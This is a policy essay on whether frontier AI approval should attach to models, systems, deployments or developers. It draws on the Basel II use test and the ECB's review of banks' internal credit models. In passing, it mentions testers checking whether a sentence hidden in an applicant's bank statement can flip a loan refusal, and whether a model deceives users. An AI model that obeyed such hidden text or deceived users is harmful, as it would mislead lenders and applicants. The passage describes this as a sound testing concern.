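# Should frontier AI oversight certify deployments or models? Lessons from the use test in bank supervision

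## What a safety certificate can attach to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Governments have begun to decide which of these models companies may release. In the United States, according to the campaign group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and three states have enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks. If this leads to an approval scheme, officials will have to decide whether to approve the model itself, as its developer supplies it, or a particular deployment of it, such as its use in one hospital.

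The choice matters because a certificate covers only the thing it names. The hospital could still use a certified model unsafely, and certifying the hospital's arrangement gives no assurance about what someone else could do with the same model at home.

In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over the personal data used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures to it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ban applied to the service, while the data may have stayed in the model, which the remedy did not change. The paper also describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court did not blame the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the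 behaviour.

### A lender and its rented model

Suppose a consumer lender trains no AI of its own but assesses loan applications with a frontier model, which it rents over the internet from the company that trained it. The lender's engineers have written standing instructions that set out its lending policy. They have also connected a tool that fetches the applicant's credit file and a filter that blocks any recommendation based on, for example, the applicant's religion. For each application, the model returns a recommendation to approve or decline, with reasons. A loan officer reads it and decides.

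The *model* is the trained network without any instructions, tools, data or users. The *system* is the model plus the lender's instructions, credit-file tool, filter and connecting software. The *deployment* is that system operating at this lender, together with the loan officers, the applicants' data and safeguards such as a second reading of refusals. *Use* means what people do with the output, including which decisions depend on it. If the lender starts to set interest rates from the same recommendations, the use changes even though the model and the system stay the same.

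The *developer* is the company that trained the model, and the *deployer* is the lender that uses it. One company can be both, as in *internal deployment*, where a developer uses its own model to write code or run experiments inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly.

Legal definitions are close to these but don't quite match. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as any body that uses an AI system under its authority (European Commission, *Article 3*), which fits the lender. But the Act's closest term to developer is "provider", which also covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. A lender that assembled its own system could well be both provider and deployer.

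Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between model and system is often ambiguous. They propose to count as the model only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to apply them. Under that definition, the lender's instructions and any database of past cases that the system searches are outside the model. A small add-on of extra trained parameters, which engineers attach to adapt a model to a task, is part of the model. So a lender that rewrites its instructions changes the system but not the model. If it trains such an add-on on its old loan files, it changes the model and may no longer be covered by a certificate that names the model.

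Companies' own labels don't reliably show whether a document covers a model or a deployment. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

Whether a bank's loan officers count as part of an AI system depends on how the system is defined. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws borrow, described an AI system as having an "actuator", a part that acts on the world. Sun and colleagues note that on a strict reading, software that only produces a credit score has no actuator and so is not a complete AI system, because the bank's staff grant or refuse the loan. But the OECD's diagram allowed for human actuators, which would make the staff part of the system. Under the definitions above, the loan officers belong to the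 deployment, so a certificate for the system does not cover them.

### Certification, evaluation, licensing and supervision

*Certification* is a formal finding by an authorised body that a defined thing meets a standard. Permission to sell or operate the thing may depend on that finding. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international terminology standard that supplies much of the general vocabulary, reserves the term for findings by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A developer's statement that its own model meets a standard is only a declaration. If the lender checks the model before renting it, that is a second-party assessment, because the lender has a user's interest in the result.

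ISO/IEC call the thing under assessment the "object". It can be, for example, a product, a process, a system, a person, an organisation or any combination of these. The "scope of attestation" is the range of objects or characteristics that a certificate covers. This vocabulary doesn't favour any object over another, so whoever designs a scheme has to choose the object.

A safety certificate can have a very narrow scope. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes one for neural networks in high-risk uses. An authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and a range of disturbances to the input, ε. The developer must then show by statistical testing that the network's probability of failure within ε is no higher than δ. In the paper's worked example, a car's automatic emergency brake, the certificate would not cover disturbances outside ε or anything else about the car.

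An evaluation provides the evidence for a certificate but is not itself a certificate. After a tester measures how often the lender's model misreads a payslip, somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

Licensing adds a legal veto to certification. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether it may. Certificates can exist without such a regime. A company may seek certification because customers want it, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

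Supervision continues after permission is granted. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes it as a combination of two powers. Officials can obtain information that the company does not publish, and they can decide how to respond, from giving informal guidance to delaying a launch. This is broader than what ISO/IEC call "surveillance", which means repeating assessment work to keep a certificate valid. A certifier who finds a failure through surveillance can suspend the certificate, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it.

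### Four things an authority could approve

Suppose an authority approved the model that the lender rents. The authority would examine what the model can do and tends to do without any customer's additions, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. The developer would supply nearly all the evidence, because it holds the trained parameters and the training records. The same approval would serve every customer and would not cover anything specific to loans.

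Approving the system would also cover the instructions, the tool and the filter. Testers would check whether the recommendations follow the lending policy, whether the tool fetches the right person's file, and whether a sentence hidden in an applicant's bank statement can turn a refusal into an approval. The evidence would come from whoever assembled the system, here the lender's engineers, and the developer would answer for the model, whose internals the engineers cannot see. Sun and colleagues note that a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and then end up in a system that behaves differently once someone adds components. They would therefore consider the system provider's obligations separately from the model provider's.

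Approval of the deployment would cover the lender's whole decision process. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes approvals of this kind, frames the question as whether an AI may operate "here, for this purpose, under these conditions". An examiner would want to know how often loan officers overrule a bad recommendation, what happens to applicants the lender wrongly rejects, and what staff do when the model is unavailable. Only the lender has records of these things. Another lender renting the same model would need its own approval. Carpenter and Ezell see a difficulty with the evidence, since deployers may have less expertise and money for testing than developers, and may lack access to proprietary information about the model.

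Approval of the developer would cover the company rather than any single model, including how it guards its models against theft, who can stop a release, and how it uses models it does not release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits along these lines. The auditors would need a lot of information that developers hold but do not publish, including model internals, training details, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The paper also warns of "abstraction errors", its term for examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The warning mainly concerns isolated tests of models, but a lender would make the same mistake if it treated a clean audit of the developer as clearance for its own loan process.

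| Object of approval | What an examiner would look at | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Capabilities and tendencies of the bare network | Developer |
| System | Behaviour with the lender's instructions, tools and filter | Lender's engineers, with help from the developer |
| Deployment | Loan decisions, the officers who make them, the effects on applicants | Lender |
| Developer | Security, internal deployment, how the company makes safety decisions | Developer |

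An industry can have more than one kind of safety certificate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration gives a type certificate to an aircraft's design and a separate production certificate to the manufacturer that wants to build copies of it (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation applies to the molecule even more than to the firm. They doubt that frontier AI has a unit as clearly defined as a molecule, because people all along the supply chain can modify a system and change its risks.

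What brings a company under the law can also differ from what officials examine. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hybrid in which training a certain kind of model would trigger the law, which would then cover the company's risky activities in general, including those unrelated to that model. People who argue about "regulating models" sometimes mean the trigger and sometimes the examination.

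### The main positions

Some people want safety standards to apply to the most capable models themselves. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this view in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They expected voluntary certification to fall short, so they suggested backing the standards with a supervisory authority or licences.

Advocates of regulating AI by use want rules for particular activities, such as lending or policing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal that independent certificates be based on the real-world outcomes of deployed systems.

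Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. Their illustrative draft applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

The combined position is that rules should apply at several stages of a product's life. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes this as the default in many regulated fields.

Another approach involves no certification. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay written the day OpenAI released that model, argues for enforcing existing laws against crimes such as fraud and theft, regardless of the technology used, and for updating them where AI makes new crimes possible.

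The camps overlap more than you would expect from their labels. Anderljung and colleagues want intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for some rules about models and uses.

### Why banks are a useful comparison

There is little experience of certifying frontier AI to draw on, but bank supervisors have a lot of experience with a related problem. For about two decades, supervisors in many countries have approved the statistical models that banks use to estimate how likely their borrowers are to default. Once a model is approved, the bank may use its estimates to calculate how much capital (shareholder funding that absorbs losses) it must hold. Approval also depends on a use test, which requires the estimates to play an essential role in the bank's own decisions, such as whom to lend to, so a sound model that nobody in the bank relied on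 would not qualify. Supervisors have therefore had to examine models and their use together, while also supervising each bank as a whole.

Bank supervisors have had far more staff and data than anyone overseeing AI. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies as of May 2022. They report that regulators observe hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter, and that nothing similar existed for frontier AI developers at the time of writing.

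The comparison with bank supervision is inexact in places. The use test would not apply to the imaginary lender, which uses its rented model to choose borrowers and not to set its regulatory capital. A bank with an approved model has typically built it, so the developer and deployer are the same firm and a supervisor can find most of the evidence there. In the lender's case, the evidence is split between the lender and its supplier. A model of loan default also makes only one kind of forecast, which can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay. The lender's rented model can assess a loan application for one customer and write software for another, so an examiner could not judge its safety from any single outcome.

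## How the use test works in bank supervision

Some of a bank's borrowers default every year. The bank can forecast the average loss and cover it with the interest it charges and with provisions (money it sets aside for bad loans). Capital covers losses in the occasional year when they run far above the average. If these losses exceed the year's profit plus the bank's capital, the bank can't pay its own creditors.

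Banks still have a reason to hold as little capital as they can, because holding less frees resources for profitable investment, as the Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, writes international capital standards that national authorities turn into binding rules. Its 2004 standards, known as Basel II, introduced the *internal ratings-based (IRB) approach*, which lets approved banks set their capital for credit risk from their own estimates. Other banks use risk weights that regulators prescribe.

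The main estimate is the *probability of default (PD)*, the chance that a borrower defaults within one year. Under the Basel Committee's current minimum requirements for the *IRB approach*, a bank sorts its corporate borrowers into at least seven grades and bases each grade's PD on the long-run average of yearly default rates. *Loss given default (LGD)* is the share of the loan the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after selling any collateral. *Exposure at default (EAD)* is the amount the borrower would owe at default, including money it is likely to draw before then. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss.

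Banks on the "foundation" version of the internal ratings-based approach estimate the probability of default and take the other figures from their supervisors. Banks on the "advanced" version also estimate loss given default and exposure at default.

### The capital formula

The Committee fixed the formula, so a bank controls only the inputs. The calculation starts with how much a loan would lose in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. It then subtracts the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered. For a loan to a company with annual sales of at least €50 million, the formula is:

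```
D = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

K = LGD × (D − PD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

where   R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w)
        w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))
        b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²
```

- K is the capital requirement as a fraction of EAD.
- D is the borrower's probability of default in the very bad year. The Committee calls it the conditional PD.
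- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean zero, variance one) is no greater than x. G is the inverse of N, so G(0.999) is about 3.09.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. Losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average.
- R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely the value of the borrower's assets follows the general economy. It falls from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest, which more often fail for reasons of their own. The weight w determines where between those limits a borrower lies.
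- M is the remaining maturity of the loan in years, and b scales the adjustment for it. A longer loan needs more capital because the borrower has more time to deteriorate.
- ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base.
- RWA stands for *risk-weighted assets*. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, the minimum capital ratio, so 8% of RWA equals K × EAD.

D is based on a model in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. G(PD) converts the bank's estimate of the probability of default into the threshold that the company's assets would have to fall below, in ordinary conditions, for the company to default. The rest of the expression calculates how likely the assets are to fall below that threshold in a one-in-a-thousand downturn.

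Suppose a bank has a €10 million loan to a large company, with 2.5 years to run and an LGD of 45%, and estimates its PD at 0.38%. In the very bad year the PD becomes 8.3%. Multiplying that by the LGD gives a loss of 3.75% of the loan, and subtracting the expected loss of 0.17% leaves 3.58%. The maturity adjustment raises that to 4.89%, so the bank needs €489,000 of capital. Now suppose the bank had estimated a PD 22% higher, at 0.4636%.

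| | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.4636% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €17,100 | €20,900 |
| PD in the very bad year (D) | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Capital requirement (K) | 4.89% | 5.38% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €6.12 million | €6.72 million |
| Required capital | €489,000 | €538,000 |

The lower estimate saves the bank about €49,000 of capital, or 9%. On €10 billion of similar loans it would save about €49 million. LGD has a stronger effect. Because K is proportional to LGD, raising LGD by 22% would also raise the required capital by 22%.

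The Committee chose such a high confidence level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That gives some protection against honest mistakes, but a bank still gains whenever it lowers its PD estimates.

### Paragraph 444

The use test, one of the Committee's answers to this problem, first appeared in paragraph 444 of Basel II, and the current standard repeats it almost word for word as CRE36.60. A bank's ratings and its default and loss estimates must "play an essential role" in credit approval, risk management, internal capital allocation and corporate governance. The Committee does not accept a rating system that a bank designs only to qualify for the IRB approach and uses only to supply inputs to the formula. A bank may use somewhat different estimates for some internal purposes, but it must document the differences and show its supervisor that they are reasonable.

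A bank must also have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it qualifies. Improving the system during that time doesn't count against the bank.

The Basel Committee uses "rating system" to cover all the methods, processes, controls, data collection and IT that support a bank's assessment of credit risk. So the supervisor is already examining something closer to a deployment than to a statistical model alone.

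The test applies to the bank's estimates, not to the capital formula. The Committee encouraged banks to manage their risks with whatever credit models suited them best. A bank can therefore ignore the formula in its daily business, provided that it uses its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) there.

### Why reliance should make an estimate more accurate

The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006), a newsletter for banks and supervisors, explains the reasoning behind the test. If a bank uses its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) only for regulatory capital, estimating a PD of 0.38% when the true figure is 0.4636% lowers its capital requirement and causes no trouble inside the bank. The bank may also neglect the estimate without meaning to cheat, since no one there needs it to be accurate or up to date.

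Suppose the bank also sets interest rates from the same PD. It charges the company enough to cover an expected loss of €17,100 a year when the true figure is €20,900, so it undercharges by about €3,800 a year. Over many loans and several years, the shortfall should show up in its profits. Staff who use the ratings to approve loans or set limits also have reason to complain when the ratings look wrong. The Committee calls this an "automatic incentive" to maintain the quality of the systems that produce the estimates.

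Using the PD for pricing doesn't automatically make an honest estimate more profitable for the bank than a low one. If capital costs the bank 8% a year more than its other funding, saving €49,000 of capital is worth about €3,900 a year, which is almost exactly what the bank loses by underpricing the loan. These numbers are rough, and the balance would shift with the cost of capital.

A bank could do better still by keeping two PDs, an accurate one for pricing and a low one for the regulator. This would reduce its capital requirement without leading it to underprice loans. The use test therefore depends heavily on whether supervisors can detect a second set of estimates and make the bank justify it.

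Some users also have an incentive to make ratings too favorable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), which governs how EU supervisors assess the IRB approach, notes that staff who originate loans are typically inclined to assign better ratings to increase sales. If the bank uses PDs to approve loans, an optimistic PD gets the loan approved and reduces the capital requirement, so it serves both the salesperson's interest and the bank's interest in lower capital.

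Using the estimates can improve them only if people who care about losses can challenge people who want to lend. The Basel standards therefore require someone who doesn't stand to benefit from a corporate loan to assign or approve its rating. The unit that controls the rating system must also be independent of the people who make loans, and EU supervisors check that its staff's pay doesn't depend on lending.

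### What supervisors look for

The 2006 newsletter names three areas of a bank's work where use of the estimates should be visible. The *Credit risk* chapter of the Basel Committee's consolidated guidelines (2026) restates them with little change.

In strategy and planning, a bank might use the estimates to allocate capital between businesses or decide whether to buy a competitor or launch a new product. In managing credit exposures, it might use them to approve and price loans, set lending limits, monitor borrowers, calculate provisions or assess staff performance. In reporting, the estimates should appear in the credit risk information that reaches the rest of the organisation, including the people who set its strategy.

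A bank doesn't have to use the estimates everywhere. If it doesn't use them in one of these areas, the supervisor may ask why or doubt the quality of the estimates. The Committee acknowledges that supervisors will often need considerable judgement.

Four principles guide that judgement. The first is that the bank must show that it complies, mostly with documents it would keep anyway. It should identify the processes in which the estimates play an essential role, and say whether it uses the estimates directly, in part or in a derived form.

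The next principle is the centre of the test: internal use should be material enough to put "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates. An essential role needn't be an exclusive or even a primary one. The Committee gives five examples of situations that should worry a supervisor:

- The bank calculates the estimates solely for the regulator and has little or no internal incentive to ensure their quality.
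- The bank's internal processes would probably miss a decline in the estimates' accuracy, robustness or timeliness.
- The estimates rest on less data, or poorer data, than the figures the bank uses internally.
- The bank has no process for continuously improving the estimates.
- The bank has exploited the flexibility of the rules to build a rating system that gives artificially low capital requirements, inconsistent with how it measures risk internally.

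The data problem is probably the easiest of these to show, because a supervisor can compare the two datasets. It is much harder to show that a bank would fail to notice a decline in accuracy if no decline has happened yet.

The third principle deals with differences between regulatory and internal estimates. A bank can satisfy the supervisor by showing that the two are closely linked and that it has a legitimate reason for each difference. Shared underlying data, IT systems, quality checks or methods would each count as a link.

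Supervisors should give more weight to uses that matter more to the bank's decisions, and should judge compliance as a whole. A probability of default (PD) estimate that helps decide every loan application counts for more than one that appears in an occasional report. A shortfall in one process doesn't by itself mean the bank fails the test.

### Which differences are allowed

The second consultative draft of Basel II contained detailed, prescriptive language about internal use. The Committee replaced it with more flexible wording because it recognised that the estimates a bank uses internally can sensibly differ from those it uses to calculate capital. To price a five-year loan, for example, a bank needs the probability of default over all five years, while the capital formula uses a one-year probability.

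Other differences arise because regulators deliberately make estimates more cautious. They set minimum values, or floors, for estimates and require LGDs to reflect an economic downturn if losses would be higher in one. A bank forecasting its probable losses for next year has good reason to leave these adjustments out, and the Committee says the use test generally concerns estimates before floors or similar regulatory adjustments are applied. Accounting rules for provisions and different definitions of default can also produce legitimate differences.

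It is reasonable to let a bank use its basic estimate of loss given default (LGD) internally and add a downturn adjustment only for the regulator. But day-to-day use then gives the bank a reason to get only the basic figure right. The bank could make the adjustment too small without affecting any of its own decisions, so supervisors have to check the adjustment by other means.

### The test in the EU, the UK and Hong Kong

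The EU has turned the principles into a detailed procedure. Its regulation lists ten kinds of evidence that supervisors must review and eight more that they may. The required evidence includes committee minutes, the allocation of powers to approve loans, internal audit findings, data on rejected applications, and interviews with or written statements from staff and senior managers.

Supervisors must also examine *overrides*, cases where the bank used human judgement to depart from the rating system's inputs or outputs. The European Commission notes that a large number of overrides might mean the rating system lacks important information. For example, a loan officer who keeps overruling the ratings of farms may know something about farming that the model doesn't capture.

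EU supervisors check that few loans have missing or outdated ratings. They also check that the estimates play an important role in decisions to approve, reject, restructure or renew loans, in lending policy and in the monitoring of borrowers. They look at internal capital, management reporting and the monitoring of the whole portfolio too, but assess pricing only where a bank uses the estimates to set it. They must also confirm the three years of prior use, which are required partly so that staff and managers are accustomed to the estimates and understand their weaknesses before the bank's capital depends on them.

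The UK's version is much shorter. *Use and experience tests* (2024) sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, expects of banks. A bank must justify any difference between an internal estimate and a regulatory one, and the difference must be appropriate to the specific use. A bank may normally leave regulatory floors, downturn adjustments and the margin of conservatism (an addition that covers uncertainty in the data or method) out of its internal estimates.

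The PRA also expects the *rank-ordering* of borrowers, meaning their order from safest to riskiest, to play an essential role in the bank's decisions. This allows a bank to change the numbers for an internal purpose while still relying on the same ranking. But rank-ordering does not test the level of the estimates. If a bank multiplied every PD by 0.82, its borrowers would stay in the same order, and a policy of refusing the riskiest tenth of applicants would turn away the same people, but the bank would need less capital. Only uses that depend on the level of the PD, such as pricing or provisioning, could expose the error. The PRA's separate requirement to justify differences matters because it gives the supervisor a reason to compare the levels.

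Hong Kong introduced the test in phases, under a plan that its banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), set out in *The use test for internal ratings-based approaches under Basel II* (2006). The HKMA had listed 13 areas of possible use, from credit approval to staff pay. After talking to banks and foreign supervisors, it accepted that few banks could cover all of them in the early years. Banks needed to concentrate on building and validating their systems, and their managers needed time to get used to the new concepts.

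So a bank could start by using the estimates in three areas: approving credit, monitoring it, and reporting on it to senior management and the board. It also needed a definite plan for extending their use to most of the other areas. Its board or senior management had to approve the plan, and the HKMA had to agree to it.

The HKMA also shortened the required track record. It had proposed two years of prior use, already less than Basel's three, but cut this to one year for banks adopting the foundation version between 2007 and 2009. Several other supervisors planned to do the same, and the HKMA didn't want a foreign bank's Hong Kong subsidiary to wait longer than its parent. It then extended the concession to local banks for fairness. The reasons were practical, but a one-year record contains much less evidence, since a bank could complete it without going through a recession.

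The HKMA interpreted "essential role" more strictly than the Committee's general wording did. It required a "direct and observable influence" on internal decisions, and estimates that staff used only as auxiliary or reference information would not normally qualify. The bank's policies had to describe how it used the estimates, the people using them had to be able to explain their role, and internal auditors had to check regularly that practice matched policy. A bank would struggle to pass if its loan officers looked at the PD only after making up their minds.

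### Use as a supplement to validation

In *validation*, people independent of a model's builders check that the model is sound and accurate. The Basel Committee calls the use test "a necessary supplement to the overall validation process", and the standards set separate requirements for validation. A bank must show that its model predicts well, is accurate on average across the bank's borrowers, and has no known material biases. The data used to build the model must be representative of the bank's actual borrowers. Validators must test the model on borrowers and periods outside that data and regularly compare its predictions with what happened. Internal auditors or an equally independent team review the rating system every year.

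Using a model can't replace this work, because people can rely on a wrong number for a long time without noticing. For 1,000 borrowers like the company in the worked example, a PD of 0.38% implies an average of 3.8 defaults a year, and a PD of 0.4636% implies 4.6. Chance alone would typically move the yearly count by about two, even if defaults were independent. A loan officer could therefore use the lower figure in good faith for a decade. A validator can at least pool many years of data and test whether the model is biased.

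As the Committee says, widespread use shows that a bank trusts its estimates. But a bank and its models can both be wrong, particularly during a long boom when very few borrowers default. Asking loan officers whether they rely on the ratings doesn't guard against this, but the requirement to base probabilities of default on long-run averages does.

The use test puts a model's ratings in front of loan officers every day, whereas validators review the model only periodically. Loan officers also know things about their customers that never reach the database. Validators can't control how much effort the bank puts into the model, but if the bank's own profits depend on the estimates, it has more reason to pay for good data and fix the faults that validators find.

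Both methods are weakest where defaults are rare. A bank may have so few past defaults on some loans, such as those to governments or large banks, that comparing predictions with outcomes proves little. The Basel Committee suggests pooling data with other banks, comparing estimates with outside benchmarks, and reviewing how the bank developed the model. It also says that the non-statistical requirements, which include the use test, apply in full to these portfolios. But the bank wouldn't learn much from daily use either, since a lender that sees no defaults gets no sign that its PDs are too low.

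### Use as evidence about the model

A supervisor applying the use test examines a bank's decisions to judge whether to trust its estimates. If the bank relies on an estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) when lending its own money, the supervisor has more reason to rely on that estimate when setting capital requirements. Approval lets the bank use the estimate in the capital formula, but it doesn't certify that the bank's lending decisions are good.

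A bank might accurately estimate that a group of borrowers has a PD of 10% and lend to them anyway at very high interest rates. The PD would have played an essential role in approval and pricing, so the bank would have good evidence that it met the use test. Other rules would cover whether the loans were prudent for the bank or fair to the borrowers.

A bank that falls short of the IRB requirements must produce a plan to comply or show that the shortfall is immaterial. If it does neither, the supervisor reconsiders whether the bank may keep using the IRB approach, and may require it to hold more capital in the meantime. Losing permission wouldn't by itself stop the bank from using the same ratings to choose borrowers.

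The Committee hopes that the test will improve risk management, and a supervisor who reads a bank's overrides and rejected applications may well discover bad practice, but these are side benefits. The test also relies on pressure from the bank's own losses. When the bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) is too low, it loses money on loans that go bad. If the estimate is too high, the bank may turn away someone who would have repaid, and it will never find out because it didn't make the loan. Using the estimates therefore gives the bank much better information about the harm it suffers than about the harm it does to applicants.

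Suppose loan officers at the consumer lender with the rented frontier model follow its recommendation in almost every case. An examiner applying the logic of the use test would count that reliance as evidence in the model's favour, since it suggests that a firm with money at stake trusts the output. An examiner deciding whether to approve the deployment would see the same reliance as a reason to inspect it more closely, because the officers will probably pass the model's mistakes on to applicants.

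## What supervisors found when they checked how banks used their models

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began to re-examine internal models that supervisors had already approved, because it worried that banks' capital figures differed for reasons unrelated to risk. The project's final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), covers 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB directly supervised.

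The ECB and national supervisors reviewed each bank's general arrangements for its credit risk models, including how it used them, and examined the models themselves in 200 on-site investigations. Many banks went through both checks, so the project allows a rough comparison of what supervisors learn from looking at how banks use models and from looking at the models.

### The review of general arrangements

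The ECB's *Status update on TRIM* (2018), a letter to the banks about its Targeted Review of Internal Models, describes how the general review worked. In the summer of 2016 the ECB sent banks a standard request for information and documents. Its staff analysed the replies and then made short visits to the banks between October 2016 and March 2017. The review covered 55 banks and eight topics, including the use of models and the work of internal auditors.

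The ECB called breaches of existing law "findings" and practices that didn't match its published guide to the rules "deviations". It issued binding decisions about breaches but only recommendations and feedback letters about deviations. All 55 banks had deviations, and 21 also had breaches.

| Topic | Deviations | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 132 | 4 at most |
| Internal governance | 98 | 4 at most |
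| Management of model changes | 89 | 7 |
| Internal validation | 88 | 14 |
| All eight topics | 639 | 45 |

Model use accounted for about a fifth of the deviations, more than any other topic, but less than a tenth of the breaches. The wording of the use test probably explains much of this difference. A supervisor can easily establish that a bank has no policy on model changes, but it is much harder to establish that an estimate doesn't play an "essential role", because the rule allows a bank to use its estimates in some processes and not others.

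Supervisors found the most breaches in validation. Of the 21 banks that received binding decisions, five had no evidence that they had compared some of their rating systems' predictions with outcomes every year. Four did not strictly separate the people who validated models from those who developed or monitored them, and three had too few resources for robust validation.

### What was missing

Two-thirds of the 55 banks didn't use the estimates in some internal processes where supervisors encourage it. The ECB specifically mentions debt collection and recovery, and the early warning systems used to identify borrowers who are getting into difficulty.

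This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the banks failed the use test, because their estimates could still have played an essential role in approving loans and setting limits. An early warning system also has to react to events such as a payment missed last week, and a one-year probability of default (PD) may not add much to that.

The gap in debt recovery is harder to excuse. Recovery staff know how much the bank gets back from borrowers who default. If they ignore the estimates of loss given default (LGD), the bank loses the help of the people best placed to notice errors in those estimates.

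According to the ECB, 25% of the 55 banks did not monitor loans whose ratings were missing or out of date. When calculating capital, 20% of the banks either had no specific treatment for such loans or applied regulators' standard risk weights to them.

The banks' arrangements for changing models were also weak. Of the 55 banks, 62% had no formal process for re-rating borrowers and putting a new model into operation, so some borrowers could have kept ratings from the old model after the switch. At 15%, the policy on model changes lacked key elements, such as who was responsible for what. Six of the 21 banks with binding decisions (29%) either had no such policy or had not told their supervisor about material changes, meaning changes large enough to need a new assessment.

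Banks often had no process for ensuring that their directors and senior managers understood the rating systems. At 31% of the 55 banks, internal auditors had not reviewed some of the rating systems. This is a problem for supervisors who rely on auditors to check that practice matches policy.

The review mostly tested whether a bank had the right policies and processes, and less directly whether people relied on the estimates. A bank could describe in a questionnaire how PDs feed into loan approval even if its loan officers ignored them. A supervisor would be more likely to discover this by looking at rejected applications and interviewing loan officers.

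The ECB dealt with the 45 breaches, including any breaches of the use requirements, by imposing obligations, which are orders to fix a fault by a deadline. By the ECB's definition, an obligation doesn't limit the use of a model or postpone permission to use it, but the ECB may revoke the permission if the bank misses the deadline. The ECB reported only totals, so readers can't tell whether any bank came close to losing its permission over the use test.

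### The investigations of the models

The on-site investigations were far more intensive, taking about 30 weeks on average, including 14 weeks on site. A team investigating credit risk had about nine members. The teams read documentation, interviewed staff and ran their own tests on the bank's data. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 investigations dealt with credit risk, 31 with market risk (losses on trading) and eight with counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other side of a trade defaults).

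The whole project produced more than 5,800 findings, including the 45 from the general review. The ECB rated about 30% of those from on-site investigations as high or very high in severity. Some findings arose because national supervisors had previously understood the rules differently or because guidance had been unclear, rather than because banks had been careless.

Severe problems were more common in LGD estimates than in PD estimates. Among investigations of models for consumer and small-business loans, 95% of those that examined LGD produced at least one severe finding about it, compared with 67% for PD. In every one of these investigations, supervisors found faults in how the bank calculated its losses on past defaults, which LGD estimates are based on. In about a third of cases, banks couldn't connect a restructured loan to the loan it had replaced, which makes it hard to calculate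 the loss on the original default.

In *Interim update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)*, ECB official Ibel (2019) reported that inspectors had found data quality problems at every bank they had investigated by then.

Some of the errors were simple. Banks must average their yearly default rates, but inspectors found in several investigations that banks had instead divided total defaults over the whole period by total borrowers. The ECB illustrates the effect with an imaginary bank that has 25 defaults among 500 borrowers in its first year and, after growing steadily, 55 among 2,400 in its seventh. The average of its seven yearly rates is 3.1%, but the incorrect method gives 2.7% because it gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a lower default rate.

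If a fault made capital requirements too low, the ECB could impose a limitation, which restricts or modifies the use of a model until the bank fixes the fault. Of 253 decisions that followed the on-site investigations, 186 (74%) contained at least one limitation.

A common limitation was a multiplier on the bank's PDs, usually between 1.1 and 1.2. For the €10 million loan in the earlier example, a multiplier in that range would raise the required capital from €489,000 to between €512,000 and €534,000. When inspectors seriously doubted a bank's LGD estimates but could not reliably calculate the size of the error, the ECB required the bank to use LGDs at least as high as those regulators prescribe for banks on the foundation version of the internal ratings-based approach.

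The ECB estimated that its decisions would increase the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. Credit risk accounted for more than 90% of the increase.

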